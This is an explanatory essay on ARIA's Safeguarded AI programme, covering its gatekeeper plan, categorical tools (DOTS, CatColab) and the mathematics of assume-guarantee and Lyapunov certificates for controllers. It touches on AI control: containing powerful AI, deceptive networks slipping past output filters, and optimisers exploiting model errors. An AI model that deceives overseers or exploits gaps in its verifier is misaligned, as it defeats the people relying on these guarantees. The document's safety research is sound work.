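A small Petri net shows how joining and comparing work together. A factory has one move, *make*, which turns a kit of ingredients into a dose of medicine. A clinic has one move, *treat*, which uses up a dose and a waiting patient and produces an empty vial and a treated patient. We join the two nets by declaring that the factory's doses and the clinic's doses are the same. The combined net has two moves and five kinds of token: kits, doses, empty vials, waiting patients and treated patients.

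The system starts with two kits and three waiting patients. An AI scheduler decides when to make doses and when to treat patients. The doses have to stay in a fridge that holds two, and the specification is that the fridge never overflows.

To prove this, we simplify each part. In the simplified factory, kits and doses both count as "units", so making a dose turns a unit into a unit. In the simplified clinic, doses and vials count as units and all patients count as "patients", so a treatment takes a unit and a patient and gives back a unit and a patient. Both simplifications count doses as units, so they agree on the part that the nets share and combine into a simplification of the whole. Neither making a dose nor treating a patient changes the total number of units, so it stays at its starting value of two. Every dose is a unit, so the fridge never holds more than two doses.

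The proof works for any scheduler, including one that nobody understands. But it can fail if we add a supplier that delivers new kits, because a delivery adds a unit without using one up. After one delivery, the scheduler could make three doses before treating anyone. The verifier would then have to examine the scheduler's decisions and show that the scheduler never makes a dose when the fridge is full, or a gatekeeper would have to block that move.

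The argument for a net this small is easy to find without DOTS. The theory is meant to extend the same reasoning to systems with thousands of parts, and to parts that involve probabilities or continuous change, without requiring a new proof each time that the simplifications combine.

### CatColab and the categorical core

The best-known software in this line of work is CatColab, a web application for building formal models in a group. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced its first, very early release that October. The institute wants users to start from loose notes and end with a large team's model that a computer can simulate. The model is a formal object, and the picture on the screen is one view of it. According to *ACT for modeling*, developers are implementing ideas from DOTS in CatColab for scientists in general.

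*0002 DoubleTT*, a design note for CatColab, describes the software's first method of composing systems. A user equates objects in one model with objects in another of the same kind, as we equated the factory's doses with the clinic's. To build our example this way, they would define the two nets separately, then define a third model that contains both and equates the two kinds of dose.

CatColab's foundations were still changing in 2026. The software originally treated every model as a structure made of categories. In *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) explains that this does not usefully fit many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations and stock-flow diagrams, and proposes a version based on plain sets. Ammann lists differential equations among the modelling languages that the programme's common framework should accommodate. In *More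 Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, Cuffaro (July 2026) presented work on connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a separate program for equations that describe several interacting physical processes.

A second piece of software, the "categorical core", is meant to let programmers work directly with concepts from category theory. John Baez's Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) names Amar Hadzihasanovic and Owen Lynch among the people likely to build this software. Our net would be a natural test for it, since a program would have to store the two nets, glue them along the doses and do the same with the two simplifications.

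Besides a modelling tool, Ammann's plans for the infrastructure include a database in which many AI agents work on models and proofs at once, each with its own copy. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so users could rely on everything stored there as far as they trust the proof checker and its axioms. People would mainly audit the specifications and assumptions.

### The plan of 2024

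Dalrymple published the first version of the programme thesis in February 2024, and the £59 million programme began in the middle of that year. Its goal was to demonstrate a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help people write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs, which a simple, trusted program would check. Developers would then train an AI system for one task, such as balancing an electricity grid, in a form the verifier could handle.

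The work had three parts. Theorists and programmers would build the languages and tools, a machine learning organisation would adapt frontier models to use them, and applied teams would show that the result was useful. Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

As part of the plan's theory of change, Dalrymple argued that rival developers might agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Scientists would first have to convince them that this approach would make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation then becomes a rational choice for each developer. The plan relied on mathematics to make the approach practical and on a successful demonstration to change the developers'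 beliefs.

ARIA funded 22 theory projects. In February 2025 it opened a £14.2 million call for three to six teams to write the platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). It planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning part. ARIA described a secure facility in which powerful AI would stay contained while it produced narrower systems with guarantees for particular uses.

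### The changes of 2025 and 2026

ARIA cancelled the machine learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to create, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

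The theory work also narrowed that month. About 60 people met in Edinburgh, and Baez reported that Dalrymple had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project. David Jaz Myers had been due to merge all their formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. The main project would now consist of the categorical core, DOTS and some example applications, while the other teams could work on whatever they liked. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for errors. ARIA's August 2026 list marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and 7 as closed. The two accounts are compatible if some teams kept their funding but no longer contributed to the central design.

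By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, had succeeded him as director. In her revised thesis she drops the plan for an international agreement built around gatekeepers, because she considers timely consensus less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software, hardware and control systems with proofs of correctness. According to ARIA's programme page, events had also refuted a hypothesis behind the original applications, namely that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

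ARIA has made cybersecurity the programme's first priority. It dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems but let existing projects finish. One of these, SAILS, had interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In place of the dropped call, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for components fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and clearly stated assumptions.

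This has good precedent. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. Proofs of this kind have taken a lot of work, which AI could greatly reduce. But Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it remains hard to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

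The new focus weakens the connection with category theory. Engineers verified seL4 with established proof tools, and according to Ammann's thesis, the application teams will use "current capability" while the tooling teams make longer-term bets. If the eight projects succeed, they will show that AI can help prove software secure. They will support the case for category theory only if the teams use the categorical tools and do better with them than without.

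The change also affects which harms the programme could prevent. The gatekeeper was supposed to control what a powerful AI system does. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, would protect a power station from attack by a person, a criminal's AI tool or an AI system acting alone, but it would not change the attacking AI system.

### The missing theory document

Baez reported that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to write a thesis of about 300 pages by September 2026 on how the whole framework fits together. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a "dissertation-length" definition of the programme's languages as an intended output. No public version of the thesis seems to have appeared by early December.

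Until it appears, nobody outside the programme can assess its theorems. Ammann's thesis suggests what it should contain. She wants a reference definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates, with exact meanings, rules for joining them, a format computers can store and a library of results about which properties still hold after joining. The most important test will be whether one set of rules can handle a system that is partly continuous, partly random and partly unknown, and let users prove a bound on harm like the one above.

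Meanwhile, the theorists have published several papers. Libkind and Myers constructed theories of systems for the three kinds of joining in the table. They left the time-varying behaviour of systems, and proofs based on assumptions and guarantees, to later papers, which have since appeared. A history can be treated as a map from a clock, and *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) extends this idea to systems that involve chance or have several possible next states. A model with both kinds of uncertainty would need this extension. Capucci and Myers worked out proof rules for stability. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) compares DOTS with an earlier version of the theory, and Nachmany (2026), in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, connects DOTS with a categorical treatment of logic.

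These works make steady progress on the mathematics, but none of them verifies an AI system in use. The published software is at a similar stage. CatColab is available. In Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a group that works with other teams in the programme describes proof-of-concept software for a more expressive kind of Petri net, with random and continuous changes. In November 2026, ARIA's programme page still described the assurance toolkit as something its teams were building and testing.

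### Models of systems and models of learners

Categorical cybernetics and Safeguarded AI both use lenses, but for different purposes, so the shared structure does not by itself make the programme an application of the mathematics of learning. DOTS uses Moore machines to describe the room, the grid or the patient, and the controller connected to them. A Moore machine's backward map gives the next state, whereas a learner's carries gradients to the weights.

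The programme hardly uses the theory of learners. Ammann needs the language to include neural networks because a specification may concern a system that contains one. She says this poses little theoretical difficulty, because a neural network is "a continuous function". The details of its layers matter mainly for storing it and computing with it efficiently. The model does not describe the network's training.

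The cancelled machine learning part would have dealt more with training. For instance, developers would have fed the verifier's counterexamples back to the network as training data. That plan relied on established methods from reinforcement learning and verification and did not depend on describing the learner as a lens. One of the closed theory projects, Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, did concern learning, but it belonged to a different mathematical tradition. Training still has a role in the current plan, because a neural network can learn to produce a certificate that a system is stable. The checker then examines the finished certificate, regardless of how the network found it.

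Capucci accurately described the work as "next-gen control theory". In the same discussion, a commenter, Alex, objected that networks can be deceptive, and that filtering their outputs isn't enough without a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing the box, not the genie. That division of labour is reasonable if the world model covers every way the network can affect the world. If it misses one, the box gives no protection there, and understanding the network's inner workings might have revealed the danger.

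Safeguarded AI therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim that a mathematics of learning leads to safety. If the programme succeeds, it will support the related claim that a compositional mathematics of systems helps people verify what an AI controller does. The proof about the factory and the clinic would be the same whether the scheduler came from gradient descent, a human programmer or a table of random numbers.

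The theory of learners could still matter for a controller that keeps learning during use, because a proof about a fixed function may no longer hold after the next update. In the one-weight model from the start, each update cut the error to a tenth of its previous size. If the input is 5 instead of 3, with the same starting weight, target and learning rate, the output starts at 10, and the first update changes the weight to −0.5 and the output to −2.5. The error grows in size from 5 to 7.5, and every further update multiplies it by −1.5.

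Checking the network at p = 2 would not reveal this. Since gradient descent is also a Moore machine, a modeller could add it to the wiring diagram and verify the controller and its training together. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1x², which shrinks a non-zero error only if x² is more than 0 and less than 20. The guarantee for this learner would therefore have to require training data in which x is non-zero and stays between about −4.47 and 4.47.

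## Proving safety part by part with lenses

The guarantee for that learner is useful only if whoever supplies its training data keeps the data in range. Most guarantees about parts come with a condition like this. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers state these conditions as assumptions, then check that the joined parts meet them. Capucci and Myers trace the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who formulated it in 1985.

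The method avoids checking every joint state of the system, the number of which multiplies with each added machine. Safe parts can form an unsafe whole, so the method helps only if the checks on the connections are sound and much smaller than a check of the whole system. In an April 2026 paper partly funded by the Safeguarded AI programme, Capucci and Myers use lenses to prove soundness for a wide family of machines at once.

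### Certified machines

A certified machine is a Moore machine with three conditions attached: a safe set φ of states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs. If u is the machine's update map and v is its output map, two implications must hold:

φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i))
φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

Under the first implication, an acceptable input takes a safe state to a safe state. Under the second, every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee. If the machine starts in a safe state and every input is acceptable, the first implication keeps it safe after one step, then after two, and so on.

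Each of the machine's two maps has a corresponding implication with the same inputs and result. Capucci and Myers build their theory on this observation. A certified machine is itself a Moore machine, made from sets in which some elements are marked as acceptable, and its maps must take acceptable elements to acceptable elements. It is therefore also a lens, so the usual rule for composing lenses applies.

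For example, machine 1 has a single number s as its state and output, and receives an input a:

next s = 0.5·s + a

Its safe set is |s| ≤ 1 and its assumption is |a| ≤ 0.5. In the worst case the next state is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1, which is still safe. Machine 2 has a number t as its state and output, and receives s:

next t = 0.5·t + 0.25·s

Its safe set is |t| ≤ 0.5 and its assumption is |s| ≤ 1. The worst case is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is also safe. Each machine outputs its state, so its guarantee is the same as its safe set.

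### Certified wiring

The wiring diagram's certificate also has two implications. First, the inner machines' guarantees and the outside assumption must together imply every inner machine's assumption. Second, the inner machines' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole.

Under the rule for joining, the joined system has a certificate if every machine has one and the wiring diagram does too, so nobody has to examine the joint system's updates. The joined system's safe set contains the joint states in which every machine is in its own safe set.

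Suppose machine 1 feeds machine 2 in series. The outside assumption is |a| ≤ 0.5, which is exactly what machine 1 needs. Machine 1 guarantees |s| ≤ 1, which is what machine 2 needs. Machine 2 guarantees |t| ≤ 0.5, which becomes the guarantee for the whole series, so the series passes.

In a feedback loop, machine 2's output also determines machine 1's input, so each machine's assumption depends on the other's guarantee. This is not circular, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If both states are safe now, both outputs are within their limits now, so both inputs are acceptable and both states are safe at the next step. The argument would fail for parts that respond instantly, such as two wires that each copy their input to their output with no delay. Each wire satisfies "the output is at most 1 if the input is at most 1", but a loop made of the two could carry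 the value 100 forever.

The table shows what happens when we close the loop in three different ways.

| Feedback | Inputs a that machine 1 may receive | Check | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = t | −0.5 to 0.5 | passes | stays within both limits |
| a = 2t | −1 to 1 | fails | grows by about 21% per step in the long run |
| a = −2t | −1 to 1 | fails | swings back and forth and dies away |

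The first loop only just passes the check. If it starts at s = 1 and t = 0.5, it stays there forever, so the certificate shows that the loop remains within its limits but not that it returns to zero. From the same start, the second loop takes s to 1.5, 1.75 and 2.125 in three steps. Its rejection was correct, because its update matrix has an eigenvalue of about 1.21, the factor by which the loop's values grow per step in the long run.

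### A stable loop that the check rejects

The loop with a = −2t is stable, since its eigenvalues have modulus of about 0.87. The check was still right about the original limits, because from s = 1 and t = 0.5 the loop reaches s = −1.25 on the second step. We might hope to find better limits, say |s| ≤ S and |t| ≤ T. The worst cases for the next step require

0.5·S + 2·T ≤ S, so T is at most S/4
0.25·S + 0.5·T ≤ T, so T is at least S/2

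which is impossible unless both limits are zero. Off-centre intervals fail for the same reason, since the calculation depends only on their widths.

But this loop does have safe starting points. At every step, the quantity s² + 8t² is multiplied by 0.75, so if it starts at or below 1, s stays between −1 and 1 forever. These starting states form an ellipse, whereas two separate limits always form a rectangle. As with the airlock's doors, the safe region cannot be described by a separate condition for each part. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. It never certifies an unsafe loop, provided the checks are correct, but it rejects some safe ones. An engineer who needs this loop can certify the two machines together as a single machine and then use that machine in a larger diagram.

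The intervals fail because they record the size of a signal but not its sign, so they treat a = −2t like a = 2t. A steady input of size 1 eventually drives machine 1 to 2 and machine 2 to 0.5. One trip around a loop with a = k·t therefore multiplies a steady signal by 2 × 0.5 × k = k, and suitable intervals exist only if k is between −1 and 1. Control engineers call such a requirement a *small-gain condition*.

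According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), most methods for building certificates from parts use either small-gain conditions or dissipativity, which tracks an energy-like quantity as it passes between parts. Dissipativity can handle the rejected loop. In one step, s² changes by −0.75s² + s·a + a², and 8t² changes by −6t² + 2·s·t + 0.5s². Each formula uses only one machine's update rule. With a = −2t, the terms s·a and 2·s·t cancel, leaving a total change of −0.25s² − 2t², which is never positive. So a part-by-part proof exists, but it needs more informative conditions than a limit on each signal.

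### Several possible next states

When a machine's next state is not fixed, Capucci and Myers require a rule for deciding whether a set or a probability distribution of next states counts as safe. If several next states are possible, the natural rule is that all of them must be safe, and this rule still works when we join machines.

Safety is harder to prove part by part when it involves probabilities. Suppose we call a step safe if the next state is safe with probability at least 99%. Two independent machines that just meet this standard are both safe with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so the pair does not meet it. Requiring certainty avoids the problem but makes the probabilities pointless. A useful theory has to track how much risk each part adds. Capucci and Myers list partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions under chance and incomplete information,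 as the example they most want to develop further.

### Transfer along a simulation map

The other proof rule lets engineers certify a simple machine and apply the result to a detailed one. A simulation map σ sends each state of the detailed machine to a state of the simple one. Updating the detailed machine and then applying σ must give the same result as applying σ and then updating the simple machine, and the inputs and outputs must match. If the simple machine has a certificate, the detailed machine gets one too, and its safe states are those that σ sends to safe states of the simple machine. The proof about the medicine fridge had this form.

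Suppose two motors push on the same beam with forces p and q, and their controller updates them as follows:

next p = 1.25·p − 0.75·q + 0.5·a
next q = −0.75·p + 1.25·q + 0.5·a

Adding the two lines gives next (p + q) = 0.5·(p + q) + a. The total force therefore behaves exactly like machine 1, and σ(p, q) = p + q is a simulation map. Machine 1's certificate shows that the total stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there and |a| ≤ 0.5.

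But if the motors start at p = 1 and q = −1 with no input, the next values are 2 and −2, then 4 and −4. The total stays at zero while the motors push against each other harder and harder, until something breaks. The transferred certificate is correct but covers only what the simulation map preserves, so whoever chooses the map must make sure it preserves the quantity that can cause harm.

Since a history is also a map, from a clock to the machine, a certificate transfers to every history in the same way.

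### Returning to rest

In many applications, a disturbed system should also settle back to rest. Engineers prove this with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity φ that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that tends to fall over time, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. For systems with inputs, the usual goal is *input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A bounded input can push a system with this property only a bounded distance from rest, and the system returns to rest once the input stops.

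Capucci and Myers bring this into the same framework by replacing yes-or-no conditions with numbers. For a system whose state x changes continuously, a certificate consists of functions φ, α and γ that satisfy

dφ/dt + φ − λ(φ) ≤ α(a)
γ(output) ≤ φ(x)

where dφ/dt is the rate at which φ changes. The function λ is the *slack*, the part of φ's natural decay that connections between parts have already used up. For the system to be stable, the remainder φ − λ(φ) must still increase from zero without limit as φ grows.

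Consider the system dx/dt = −x + a, which moves steadily towards its input, with φ = x²/2. The chain rule gives

dφ/dt = x·(−x + a) = −x² + x·a
dφ/dt + φ = −x²/2 + x·a = a²/2 − (x − a)²/2 ≤ a²/2

so α(a) = a²/2 is a valid choice and no slack is needed. If the input stays between −1 and 1, φ settles at or below 1/2, which means that x settles between −1 and 1.

Now let this system feed a second one, dy/dt = −y + x. Write φ₁, α₁ and γ₁ for the first system's functions and φ₂ and α₂ for the second's. Adding the two certificates gives

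d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt + φ₁ + φ₂ ≤ α₁(a) + α₂(x)

The term α₂(x) is a problem because x is now an internal signal, and the certificate for the whole may mention only the outside input a. To remove the term, we need a slack function κ with

α₂(x) ≤ κ(γ₁(x))

In other words, the first system's guarantee must be strong enough to cover the second system's assumption. Since γ₁ ≤ φ₁ ≤ φ₁ + φ₂, we can then replace α₂(x) with κ(φ₁ + φ₂) and move it to the left-hand side. In their example of systems in series, Capucci and Myers write this condition with α₁ instead of α₂. This must be a slip, because their definitions and verbal explanation both require α₂.

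If we use x²/2 and y²/2 for the two systems, then α₂(x) and γ₁(x) are both x²/2. The slack κ(φ) must be at least φ, which cancels all the decay. This leaves only d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt ≤ a²/2, which allows the total to grow forever under a constant input, so the attempt fails even though the joined system is stable.

We can repair it by doubling the first function to φ₁ = x². Its assumption becomes α₁(a) = a², and its guarantee becomes γ₁(x) = x², twice what the second system needs. Half of the decay is now enough as slack, so

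d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt ≤ a² − (φ₁ + φ₂)/2

and the joined system has a valid certificate. For inputs between −1 and 1, the total settles at or below 2, which implies that y settles between −2 and 2. In fact y settles between −1 and 1. Doubling happens to be the best choice here, since other multiples of x²/2 give an even looser bound.

The order in which engineers join the parts can also affect whether the system can be certified. Suppose we add a third system of the same kind, with each Lyapunov function weighted twice as heavily as the next. Slacks add in Capucci and Myers's rule, so if we join the first two systems and then attach the third, each connection uses half of the decay and none is left. If we join all three with a single wiring diagram, a slack of one half covers both connections, because each uses a different system's decay. Software based on these rules would need to choose the weights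 and the grouping well, or it would reject systems that it could have certified.

### Contracts without category theory

The rules for joining assume that we already have the certificates. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that designing contracts, especially for loops, is much harder than using them. They study networks of linear systems, like our two machines but with controllers and random disturbances. Each system treats its neighbours' influence as one more disturbance of limited size. A score measures how far the actual influences exceed the assumed ones, and it reaches zero when all the contracts match. The score is convex, which means it has no low points other than its lowest value, so a computer can improve the contracts step by step by following its slope downward.

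In tests on random networks, this method handled a system with 100 state variables in 3.6 seconds, while the faster of two centralised methods took 961 seconds. At 200 variables both centralised methods ran out of time. The largest network had 20,000 variables and took 217 seconds, not counting the time to set up the equations. But Ghasemi and colleagues had to weaken the links as the networks grew so that contracts would exist, from a coupling strength of 0.1 at 100 variables to 0.00001 at 20,000. At that strength the systems hardly affect one another, so the result is little evidence that the method works on large networks with strong links.

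Similar methods work for software. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) verify protocols that keep several computers in agreement. Such proofs usually need an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and implies safety. The safe set φ provides this for a Moore machine. For a large protocol, the invariant can be very complicated because every step of the whole system must preserve it. Dardik and Kang divide the protocol into components and find a simpler invariant for each one, under an assumption about the others. Together, these local invariants form an invariant for the whole protocol. With some human help, they proved that a protocol used by the database company MongoDB is safe, which no existing automatic tool could do.

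### Certificates for neural controllers

Researchers also train neural networks to produce certificates. They typically train two networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function for the system it controls. Training penalises the networks for any sampled state where the function fails to fall. Passing this test at the sampled states doesn't prove that the function falls at the states between them, so a separate program checks the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data and try again.

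Checking a whole system this way soon takes too much computation. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow for disturbances and speed up the check with tighter bounds on how fast the networks' outputs can change. Their six test systems range from an inverted pendulum to a planar model of a drone and a robot arm. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) covers a pendulum and a path-tracking system. In a comparison on dense linear systems in *SCORE* (2026), combinations of neural networks and exact logical solvers could handle only two dimensions in ten minutes. *SCORE*'s own method reached 500 dimensions, but it provides statistical evidence instead of a proof.

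Working part by part helps a great deal when the parts are alike. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers for lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. They want to prevent a disturbance from growing as it passes from one agent to the next, as when light braking can turn into a traffic jam. Each agent has its own Lyapunov function, whose value at the next step must be at most a weighted sum of the current values for that agent and its neighbours, plus a term for outside disturbances. The weights for each agent must add up to less than 1, which is a small-gain condition. The verifier can check each agent using only its neighbourhood, and one check covers all the agents in the same position.

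Retraining and verification took about 18 minutes for a line of 50 vehicles, the same as for 10. Without the shortcuts, the 50-vehicle case did not finish in four hours. The method also handled 20 drones and 50 power inverters. In a simulation with a large, slow disturbance, the original controller multiplied speed errors by up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the certified controller kept the factor just below 1.

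Zhou and colleagues also allow for errors in their model of each vehicle. If the Lyapunov function changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the state, and the model's predictions are off by at most 0.01, the verifier must find a margin of at least 0.02. The proof then applies to the true dynamics, provided the error bounds are right.

Two later papers extend the approach. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) allows for communication delays. Verification took a little over six minutes for both 10 and 50 vehicles, whereas verifying the whole system directly did not finish in five hours even for 10. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds safety to stability, so robots must reach their targets without entering forbidden states. It also lets each robot's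 neighbourhood change as the robot moves.

This is strong evidence that part-by-part proofs can make verification practical for learned controllers, but it comes from simulations with very small networks. The controllers and Lyapunov functions in the 2025 paper have three layers, with 64 units in each hidden layer. The savings also depend on repetition, since a line of fifty identical vehicles needs few separate checks but fifty different machines could need fifty.

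The largest recent result treats the system as a whole rather than part by part, and relies on monotonicity. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies oscillator networks with up to 13,659 states and traffic networks with up to 1,000. In a *monotone* system, raising any state or input never lowers any later state. If only high values are dangerous, as with a tank that can overflow, the verifier can check just the worst corner of each region. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of states.

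Our loops with a = t and a = 2t are monotone, but the one with a = −2t is not, because raising t lowers the next s. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the usual embedding doesn't help with the a = −2t loop, because it tracks an upper and a lower bound for each state, and the gap between the bounds grows just as the a = 2t loop does.

### What the categorical form adds

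For our two machines, the categorical rules lead to the same arithmetic as an ordinary small-gain argument. Engineers could already replace one part with another that has the same contract without rechecking the rest of the system, but category theory contributes something more general.

First, Capucci and Myers show that anyone who supplies a few ingredients, such as a suitable rule for when a change of state is safe, gets both proof rules at once, without having to prove them separately for each kind of machine. The continuous case does not quite fit their general construction because of the slack, so they build it by hand, but it obeys the same two rules. This could save work for programmers who want one tool to handle software, physical equipment and chance.

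Second, an engineer can certify a wiring diagram once, on its own, and use it with any machines whose contracts fit. Certified diagrams also compose, so one can go inside another. Because the theory follows DOTS, the rules for joining and for transfer belong to a single algebra.

Neither contribution helps find certificates or speeds up the checks, which were the hard steps in every experiment above. Ghasemi and colleagues needed the convex score, Zhou and colleagues repeated agents, and Alavi and colleagues monotone dynamics. A general theory might let one tool combine such methods, such as a learned certificate for a vehicle, an invariant for its software and a simulation map for its engine. Capucci and Myers leave this practical work for later and do not test their rules on any benchmark.

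Capucci and Myers also plan to cover requirements beyond staying in a safe set. For instance, a hospital's alarm system should eventually bring a nurse to every patient who calls. Such requirements concern whole histories rather than single states. Capucci and Myers hope to handle them with *supermartingale certificates*, which resemble Lyapunov functions but only need to decrease on average. Other researchers already use these certificates for systems that involve chance, so the remaining task is to make them work part by part.

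## What a proof about a model says about the world

A certificate holds for the machine that somebody wrote down. Take the first machine from the proofs above, whose rule is

next s = 0.5·s + a

Its certificate establishes that s stays between −1 and 1 as long as the input a stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose engineers build the device and its true coefficient is 0.6. From s = 1, an input of 0.5 takes the state to 1.1, above the limit, and if the input stays at 0.5 the state climbs towards 1.25. The proof is correct for the model, but it doesn't cover the device, which has a slightly different coefficient.

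Joining parts can make a small error worse. When a = t, this machine and the second one feed each other in a loop that could stay at s = 1 and t = 0.5 forever. With 0.6 in place of 0.5, its values grow by about 5% per step in the long run.

The modellers can repair the certificate by allowing for any coefficient from 0 to 0.6. In the worst case the next state has size 0.6 + |a|, so the input a must satisfy |a| ≤ 0.4. The second machine guarantees only |t| ≤ 0.5, so the check now correctly rejects the loop. If the modellers know only that the coefficient is at most 0.9, the input must stay within 0.1. If they can't rule out a coefficient of 1, the only input the first machine can accept is zero.

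Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of caution wherever it is feasible, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it is feasible outside narrow settings.

### Allowing for more than one world

Modellers can express uncertainty by giving the verifier several models, each with a probability. Suppose they think the coefficient is 0.5 with probability 90% and 0.6 with probability 10%. If the input can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the verifier must allow for a 10% risk that the state leaves its limits. But the 10% is itself a guess. *Imprecise probability* replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them, and the verifier uses the worst distribution in the set. If experts agree only that the chance of the coefficient being 0.6 lies between 1% and 20%, the verifier must allow for a 20% risk.

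An upper bound on the chance of failure can be much higher when we don't know how failures are related. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation for two redundant components, such as a camera and a laser scanner that both detect obstacles. If each fails at most 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together at most 0.01% of the time. If we don't know whether the failures are independent, the bound is 1%, because the same fog might blind both.

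A set of models helps only if it includes the true model. A coefficient of 0.7 can break the limit even after the repair, since 0.7 + 0.4 is 1.1.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies mainly on deliberate over-approximation. She argues that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete data on the starting conditions. Andrew Dickson had called such data a requirement in a 2024 forum essay on the limits of formal verification. His essay is one of the two main critiques that Ammann answers.

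Ammann's boldest example is a virus. Nobody could measure enough to predict how often an infected person will cough. But she argues that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells would let it in. She concedes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, had already objected to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the machine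 would provably refuse to make any others. This is much easier to prove, but only because the board judges which sequences are safe without a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds also commented on the post, and called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. They can be too loose, as in the small machine, where a bound of 1 on the coefficient leaves no usable input. But a bound of 0.6 leaves four-fifths of the original range, so the objection is too sweeping. Over-approximation is useful where people already know the system well enough to set tight bounds.

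### How errors add up

If the modellers know how often their model is wrong, they can carry that figure into the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

ε must bound the chance of an error at each step, given what happened in the earlier steps. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed chance of having made no errors is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A controller that acts once a second and needs a 99% guarantee of making no errors for a whole day needs an error rate of at most about one in 8.6 million steps.

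Dickson predicted that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann answered that short guarantees are still useful, because operators can require a new proof before each period and shut the system down safely if none arrives. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they do not reduce the number of steps in a day at which the model might be wrong.

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same whatever the AI system does. Suppose testers use inputs between −0.3 and 0.3 and start the machine near zero. Even with a coefficient of 0.6, the state never passes 0.75, so the tests find no violation. But a controller rewarded for large values of s will hold the input at 0.5, where the wrong coefficient lets the state exceed the limit. A system that is better at optimising within a model is more likely to end up where the model's errors matter.

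### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that derives a monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct. The monitor checks whether the model allows each observed change, and it also checks the decisions of an unverified controller. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

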